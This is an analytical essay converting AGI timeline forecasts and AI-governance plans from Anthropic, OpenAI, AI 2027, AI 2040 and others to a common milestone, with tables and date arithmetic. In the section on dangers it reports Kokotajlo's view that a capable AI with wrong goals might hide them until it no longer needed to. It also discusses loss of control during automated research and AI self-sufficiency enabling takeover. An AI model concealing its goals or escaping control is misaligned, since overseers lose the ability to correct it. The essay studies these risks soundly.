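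Dean Ball and Cotra had earlier argued over whether Claude Opus 4.5 was AGI without an agreed test. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argued that AI agents still lag behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, which would explain why they fail at long, open-ended projects though they beat experts at single questions. But she didn't want to argue about the word. She expects AI that could survive without humans within ten years, and she suspected that many people who say we already have AGI would find that expectation "absolutely crazy". If she's right, people who say AGI has arrived may well expect slower change than people who deny it.

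### Which predictions outsiders can check

The table shows where each prediction stood in mid-November 2026.

| Prediction | Deadline | Who can judge it | Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | September 2025 | Each company, for its own code | Share of code | Greenblatt judged it missed; Anthropic later reported over 90% of its own code |
| Powerful AI (Anthropic) | 30 April or 30 June 2027 | Company staff first, outsiders later | Amodei's description or Greenblatt's tests | Pace has roughly doubled, but people still direct the research |
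| Research intern (OpenAI) | September 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI's definition, with no limit on human help | OpenAI declared it met |
| Internal AGI (Altman) | 31 December 2026 | Altman | What he would call AGI | He said "not quite yet" in August |

Outsiders can be unable to apply even a precise definition, because AI companies have stronger models than the ones they release. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress hadn't accelerated, apart from one jump. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, while METR got a higher figure of 1.9 by including unreleased models. METR also thought the risk report Anthropic published in August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

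Independent reviewers with access to internal data are a partial solution. METR reached its own conclusions and could disclose that Anthropic had removed material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defended this by saying that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment.

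In his timeline, Greenblatt expected AI on Anthropic's path to be able, by October or November 2026, to rewrite the compiler for the Rust programming language from scratch in C and match the original's performance. Anyone with enough computing power could set any released model this task and time the result. But the task tests easily checked coding, and a model could pass it long before it could run a research laboratory.

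## The plans' dates on a common scale

Comparing the plans' dates requires converting them all to one milestone. TED-AI, which is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is a good choice because several of the plans' milestones are close to it, including Anthropic's powerful AI and the "full" AGI in *Keep the Future Human*, so their dates need little adjustment. AI Futures Project also publishes forecasts for both TED-AI and the automated coder, so the estimate of the time between them comes from forecasters who considered both.

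TED-AI is a demanding standard, and people who use the term don't all mean quite the same thing. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's April 2026 forecasts, a reader who doubted that AI would soon match mechanical engineers asked whether "cognitive" covers visual and spatial work. On a literal reading of the definition, Kokotajlo gave even odds that by July 2029 AI could design a machine with many moving parts and hundreds of components, or a robot that wins a university competition. Greenblatt, in his spring post for Redwood Research, worries that the group's test, which is about remote jobs, is weaker than the group intended. He adds the requirement that, leaving aside physical work, you would rather hire the AI than the top human expert in any reasonably important field of research, so his TED-AI dates are for a slightly harder milestone than the test describes.

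I use a short gap of one year and a long gap of three years between the automated coder and TED-AI. These come from Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians in April 2026. Greenblatt's forecast implies a gap of more than three years. His medians for AI R&D parity and TED-AI are 3.5 years apart, and one of his readers noticed that his chart gives the automated coder a higher chance than parity in every year. His gap from the automated coder to TED-AI must therefore be longer than 3.5 years.

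### Three conversions worked out

OpenAI's goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. To convert it, we have to assume that OpenAI meets the goal on time, and we have to decide how hard the milestone is. OpenAI's definition allows human supervision and sets no standard of performance, so the automated coder seems the nearest match. That gives:

*March 2028 + 1 year = March 2029*

*March 2028 + 3 years = March 2031*

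If OpenAI means AI that can take over research completely, part of the gap to TED-AI will already have passed when it meets its goal. Kokotajlo's forecasts suggest that this part is about half. In April his medians were mid-2028 for the automated coder and mid-2029 for TED-AI. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report from a July interview that his median for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, about halfway between the two. Halving the gaps puts TED-AI in September 2028 or September 2029. So the same goal can give four dates for TED-AI, spread over two and a half years.

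Anthropic's post expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, a window that closes on 30 June 2027 on the generous reading. If "expect" means a chance above 50%, the implied median is no later than that day. Each copy of powerful AI would be about as capable as TED-AI, so the gap is roughly zero under either assumption:

*June 2027 + 0 = June 2027*

The zero is a judgment, but we can limit its error. Powerful AI includes nearly full automation of AI research, so it can hardly be easier to build than the automated coder. If the two were equally hard, TED-AI would follow in June 2028 or June 2030. Those dates are almost certainly too late, because Amodei's description covers much more than coding.

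*AI 2040* says that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government intervention. This date has to be converted backwards, and the two gaps above don't cover the step from TED-AI to superintelligence. The *AI 2027* story offers a rough guide. It has the superhuman coder in March 2027, something close to TED-AI in September and superintelligence in December, so the second step takes half as long as the first. Applying that proportion to both gaps, and treating 2030 as the middle of the year, gives:

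*mid-2030 − 6 months = start of 2030*

*mid-2030 − 18 months = start of 2029*

A longer gap makes this date earlier but OpenAI's date later. The second result also fits badly with the plan, in which AI research is fully automated only in 2030 or slightly before, so the first is more believable.

### The full table

Where a plan gives its own date for TED-AI or something close to it, the table uses that date. "By" marks a latest date. A dash under "Condition" means the conversion uses the date as the plan states it.

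| Plan | Day of statement | Milestone | Calendar window | Kind of date | Condition | TED-AI, short gap | TED-AI, long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, post | March 2025 | Powerful AI | September 2026 to June 2027 | Expectation | – | By June 2027 | By June 2027 |
| Anthropic, submission | 6 March 2025 | Powerful AI | Closes 20 January 2029 | Near certainty | – | By January 2029 | By January 2029 |
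| OpenAI | October 2025, repeated September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Closes March 2028 | Company goal | OpenAI meets the goal on time | March 2029 | March 2031 |
| Google DeepMind | April 2025 | Exceptional AGI | Closes end of 2029 or 2030 | Possibility | – | No date can be recovered | No date can be recovered |
| *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | Superintelligence | Closes end of 2029 or 2030 | Near certainty | – | By end of 2029 or 2030 | By end of 2029 or 2030 |
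| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Superhuman coder, then superintelligence | March to December 2027 | Scenario, modal year | No deliberate slowdown | September 2027 | September 2027 |
| *AI 2040*, without the plan | 9 July 2026 | Superintelligence | 2030 | Scenario year and one forecaster's median | No government intervention | Start of 2030 | Start of 2029 |
| *AI 2040*, with the plan | 9 July 2026 | Superintelligence | 2040 or later | Target for delay | Governments adopt the plan | 2035 | 2035 |
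| *A Narrow Path* | 2024 | Superintelligence | Not for 20 years | Target for delay | Governments adopt the plan | No date can be recovered | No date can be recovered |
| *Keep the Future Human* | March 2025 (fourth version) | AGI and superintelligence | None | No date | Governments adopt the plan | No date can be recovered | No date can be recovered |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 2025 | Superintelligence | None | No date | – | No date can be recovered | No date can be recovered |
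| MIRI | Standing position | Superintelligence | None | No date | Governments agree to a halt | No date can be recovered | No date can be recovered |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | 2025 | Transformation of the economy | Decades | Forecast without a year | – | No date can be recovered | No date can be recovered |

Six of the eleven plans and positions give no date that can be converted. In Google DeepMind's case this may look odd, because the company does name a year. But any system that qualifies as TED-AI also qualifies as exceptional AGI, so TED-AI arrives at the same time or later. Knowing that exceptional AGI is plausible by 2030 therefore sets neither an earliest nor a latest date for TED-AI. Aschenbrenner's statement about superintelligence is more useful, because TED-AI can't arrive after superintelligence. (His "AGI by 2027" is missing from the table because he called it only plausible.)

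*AI 2027* lets us check the conversion because it dates both milestones. Converting its coder date, March 2027, puts TED-AI in March 2028 with the short gap and March 2030 with the long one. The story puts TED-AI in about September 2027, so even the short gap is about six months too long. Part of the reason is that the story follows a "most likely" course, while the gaps are differences between medians, which tend to be longer. On AXRP, Lifland left open whether "most likely" meant the median or the mode.

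### Agreement before and after

To compare fairly how close together the dates are before and after conversion, we have to use the same plans both times. If we counted Google DeepMind's 2030 among the named years but not the converted dates, the dates would seem to move closer together only because we had dropped one. We also have to leave out plans that give only a latest date. That leaves three plans with statements from 2025 and two with statements from 2026. OpenAI is in both groups because it repeated its goal.

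| Statements | Range of named years | Range for TED-AI, short gap | Range for TED-AI, long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: Anthropic's post, *AI 2027*, OpenAI | 2027 to 2028 | June 2027 to March 2029 (21 months) | June 2027 to March 2031 (45 months) |
| 2026: OpenAI, *AI 2040* without the plan | 2028 to 2030 | March 2029 to start of 2030 (10 months) | Start of 2029 to March 2031 (26 months) |

Converting the 2025 plans' dates to a common scale moves them further apart. The named years differ by one year, but the converted dates differ by nearly two to nearly four. The increase comes entirely from OpenAI's goal, because it is the only one of the three whose milestone is well below TED-AI.

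The 2026 statements show a different pattern. Originally, OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a little over two years before *AI 2040*'s mid-2030. With the short gap, the difference shrinks to ten months. With the long gap, it is about as large as before, but OpenAI's date for TED-AI is the later one. Whether OpenAI's timeline looks faster or slower than AI Futures Project's therefore depends on the gap we assume.

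Anthropic and *AI 2027*, the most obvious case of agreement, still have similar dates on the common scale, because both put something close to TED-AI in the middle or second half of 2027. But Anthropic said it expected this, whereas the scenario's writers considered 2027 only the most likely single year. Anthropic's date was about a year earlier than Kokotajlo's April 2025 median for AGI and four years earlier than Lifland's.

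Google DeepMind, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2040* all give a date at or near 2030, but this apparent agreement disappears when the dates are converted to a common scale. Google DeepMind then gives no date for TED-AI, *Situational Awareness* gives a latest date, and *AI 2040* gives a central estimate. These results are compatible, but they don't support one another.

The titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* are thirteen years apart, but their dates for a world without intervention are only a little over two years apart, at September 2027 and the start of 2030. Part of the remaining difference comes from using Larsen's median instead of Kokotajlo's original one, and part comes from events. In its August 2026 update, AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. If progress continued at 75% of that speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027,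 and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. Adding our gaps to the first date puts TED-AI in mid-2028 or mid-2030, and adding them to the second puts it in early 2029 or early 2031. Slowing the *AI 2027* scenario to match events therefore gives dates both before and after the one in *AI 2040*.

Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagree whichever definition is used. In April, their dates were two years apart for the automated coder and four years apart for TED-AI. When a reader asked why in AI Futures Project's discussion, Lifland pointed to some of the model's inputs, but guessed that the biggest other cause of the automated coder gap was a "pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents leads to the automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland feels that it will take longer, and a clearer definition would not settle that disagreement.

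The people who supplied the numbers for *AI 2027* disagreed even more. Lifland and Jurkovic published median dates for the superhuman coder ranging from 2028 (Jurkovic) to 2033 (FutureSearch). Applying the same gap to every date leaves the earliest and latest five years apart, which is more than the whole range of the 2025 plans after conversion, even with the long gap.

### Full automation of AI research as the common milestone

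The order of the plans may simply result from choosing TED-AI as the common milestone. The main alternative is full automation of AI research, which is closer to the milestones of both OpenAI and *AI 2040*, so their dates need less adjustment.

Anthropic's date for powerful AI is a latest date on the common scale, because powerful AI has to automate research almost fully. *AI 2027* puts its superhuman AI researcher in August 2027. *AI 2040* puts full automation in 2030 or slightly before. OpenAI's goal gives March 2028 if "automated AI researcher" means full automation. If it means an automated coder, we add half of each gap, following Kokotajlo's forecasts, which gives September 2028 or September 2029.

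| Plan | TED-AI, short gap | TED-AI, long gap | Full automation of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, post | By June 2027 | By June 2027 | By June 2027 |
| *AI 2027* | September 2027 | September 2027 | August 2027 |
| OpenAI | March 2029 | March 2031 | March 2028 to September 2029 |
| *AI 2040* without the plan | Start of 2030 | Start of 2029 | 2030 or slightly before |

The order is the same as for TED-AI with the short gap. OpenAI comes before *AI 2040* on each of its three readings, though only by months on the slowest. The order changed only when we used TED-AI with the long gap, which required a date for *AI 2040* that conflicts with its own story. Anthropic and *AI 2027* are too close to say which comes first.

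Individual forecasts for this milestone need careful reading because people define "full automation" differently. In the discussion of the April update from AI Futures Project, Greenblatt gave early 2031 as his median for full automation of AI research. He later withdrew the figure as inaccurate because he had moved to slightly later dates. The Redwood Research post that followed gives early 2031 as his median for AI R&D parity, which is an easier milestone, so his forecast is later even though the year is the same.

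### Which milestone suits which danger

A plan should be ready before the danger it addresses, which may arrive long before or after TED-AI.

*AI 2040* is mainly about the risk of losing control of AI while it is improving itself. Its first principle is to prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a very capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to, so developers can't rely on noticing failures and fixing them one at a time. He also expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. They won't have time for this if research is already running at full speed, so the plan should be judged by the date of full automation.

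Whether Plan A looks timely depends on the milestone and the forecaster. In the interview's scenario, a president chooses the plan in 2028 or 2029. Kokotajlo's median for full automation is the end of 2028, so by his forecast a deal that took effect in early 2029 would have about a 50% chance of coming too late to prevent it. His April median for TED-AI is mid-2029, so the same deal would seem to come a few months before that milestone. Larsen's forecast of 2030 would put the deal about a year ahead of either milestone. A late deal could still help governments slow down what follows, but they would be negotiating after the most dangerous period had begun.

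*A Narrow Path* and MIRI want to prevent superintelligence itself, but its arrival date may also be a poor deadline for their bans, because governments may have very little time left to act once AI has taken over the research. In the takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*, the medians for the superhuman researcher and superintelligence were only nine months apart. Anyone who finds such a takeoff plausible would need the ban in force before research is automated, while someone who expects a takeoff lasting decades can wait. *Keep the Future Human* would also block AGI, which it defines in a way close to TED-AI, so the dates in the full table apply to it directly.

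A plan for dealing with job loss needs a milestone that accounts for how much AI is used as well as what it can do. In *AI 2040*, people lose their jobs despite the pause at TED-AI, and a deadline set at superintelligence would fall years after nearly everyone had stopped working. If *AI as Normal Technology* is right, most job loss could come decades after even TED-AI.

Full automation of AI research would be a particularly poor guide to employment, because it could happen while most other people's work had hardly changed. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, and says it would be much better for the world if they automated those last.

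His remarks also suggest that the danger of a few people using AI to seize power should be dated from when a company first has the system internally, even if it never sells it. Plan A would require companies to publish how they train their models and would let competitors catch up, because a company might otherwise have far better AI than anyone outside knew about.

A plan that addresses only extinction might use a later milestone, because an AI that depended on people to keep its power stations running would have a practical reason not to kill everyone. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) argued on 5 January that a population of AIs able to survive and grow without humans is plausible within five to ten years, between January 2031 and January 2036. Lee, who debated Cotra, believes it might never happen. But this milestone would make a dangerous deadline, because people could lose control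 of AI well before it could do without them, and they might not be able to regain it.

### Earlier attempts to use one definition

Lifland made one such attempt when he reconstructed past medians for AI Futures Project's January 2026 correction, treating all the old statements as dates for TED-AI. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and Lifland guessed that this implied a median of about 2070. By early 2020 the chance was 40%, which Lifland converted to a median of 2050. Assuming a constant yearly chance would give 2061 and 2047, so his guesses are reasonable, but the first could easily be off by a decade.

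His results show that the two men's forecasts have moved closer together, which separate statements would not show. In 2021 their medians were 2029 and 2060, about thirty years apart. By January 2026 they were four years apart. That change is far too large to be explained by Lifland's rounding or by shifting definitions. Almost all of the movement was in Lifland's median.

Greenblatt's spring 2026 forecasts for Redwood Research are closer to the approach in the table above. He dated the automated coder and TED-AI, both AI Futures Project terms, so that people could compare his views with the group's, and he borrowed the idea of parity from Cotra. Adding the 3.5 years between his medians to early 2031 puts his median for TED-AI around mid-2034, about a year after Lifland's.

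The exercise changed his idea of where he stood. In the discussion of the April update, he first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After looking at his numbers more carefully and moving towards slightly later dates, he wrote that he was pretty close to Lifland on both milestones, with an earlier date for the coder and a later one for TED-AI. A newspaper has little chance of correctly comparing company heads' forecasts from the years alone when even an AI safety researcher who publishes his own forecasts can misjudge his position relative to two others.

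*The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026) is a weaker source, a self-published paper that sorts forecasts by how they define AGI and offers its own. It puts "digital AGI", which covers knowledge work and software engineering, in 2031–34, and "transformative AGI", on the scale of an economic revolution, in 2038–48. Lifland's mid-2033 date for TED-AI falls within the first range and Greenblatt's mid-2034 date is at its edge, while Kokotajlo's mid-2029 date is earlier. Every converted date in the full table is also earlier than that range, except OpenAI's date when converted with the long gap and the 2035 date that depends on governments adopting Plan A.

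AI researchers disagreed by decades even when they answered the same survey question. The paper therefore goes too far when it cites their answers about tasks and occupations as evidence that most debates about AGI timelines are about definitions.

### Which rows rest on a guess

The table gives dates to the month so that readers can redo the arithmetic, but its inputs are far less precise than that. A gap of less than about a year between two converted dates is too small to count as a difference.

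OpenAI's row is the least secure because it depends on a guess about what the company means by an automated researcher, a gap taken from another person, and the assumption that OpenAI will meet a goal that its chief scientist says may be wrong. If OpenAI met that goal two years late, both of its converted dates would be two years later.

Anthropic's June 2027 date depends on reading "we expect" as a chance of at least 50% and on treating powerful AI as equivalent to TED-AI. Its January 2029 date depends only on the second assumption. The date for *AI 2040* is based on a guess that the gap between the coder and TED-AI is twice as long as the gap between TED-AI and superintelligence. If TED-AI and superintelligence arrived together, TED-AI would arrive in mid-2030, only six months later than under that guess. The September 2027 date for *AI 2027* is Greenblatt's estimate of when powerful AI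 arrives in the story, but the story's events rule out an error of more than a few months.

The row for *Situational Awareness* assumes only that Aschenbrenner's superintelligence is at least as capable as TED-AI. The entries without a date require no guess about gaps, so they are probably the most reliable part of the table.

The range, which measures how closely the plans agree, is less reliable than the individual rows because it depends only on the earliest and latest dates. Without OpenAI's plan, the 2025 range would shrink from between 21 and 45 months to about three months, and 2026 would have only one plan left. The finding that the 2025 plans disagree more than their years suggest therefore depends on the row with the most guesswork. The four-year gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for TED-AI is more reliable, because both men forecast that milestone themselves.
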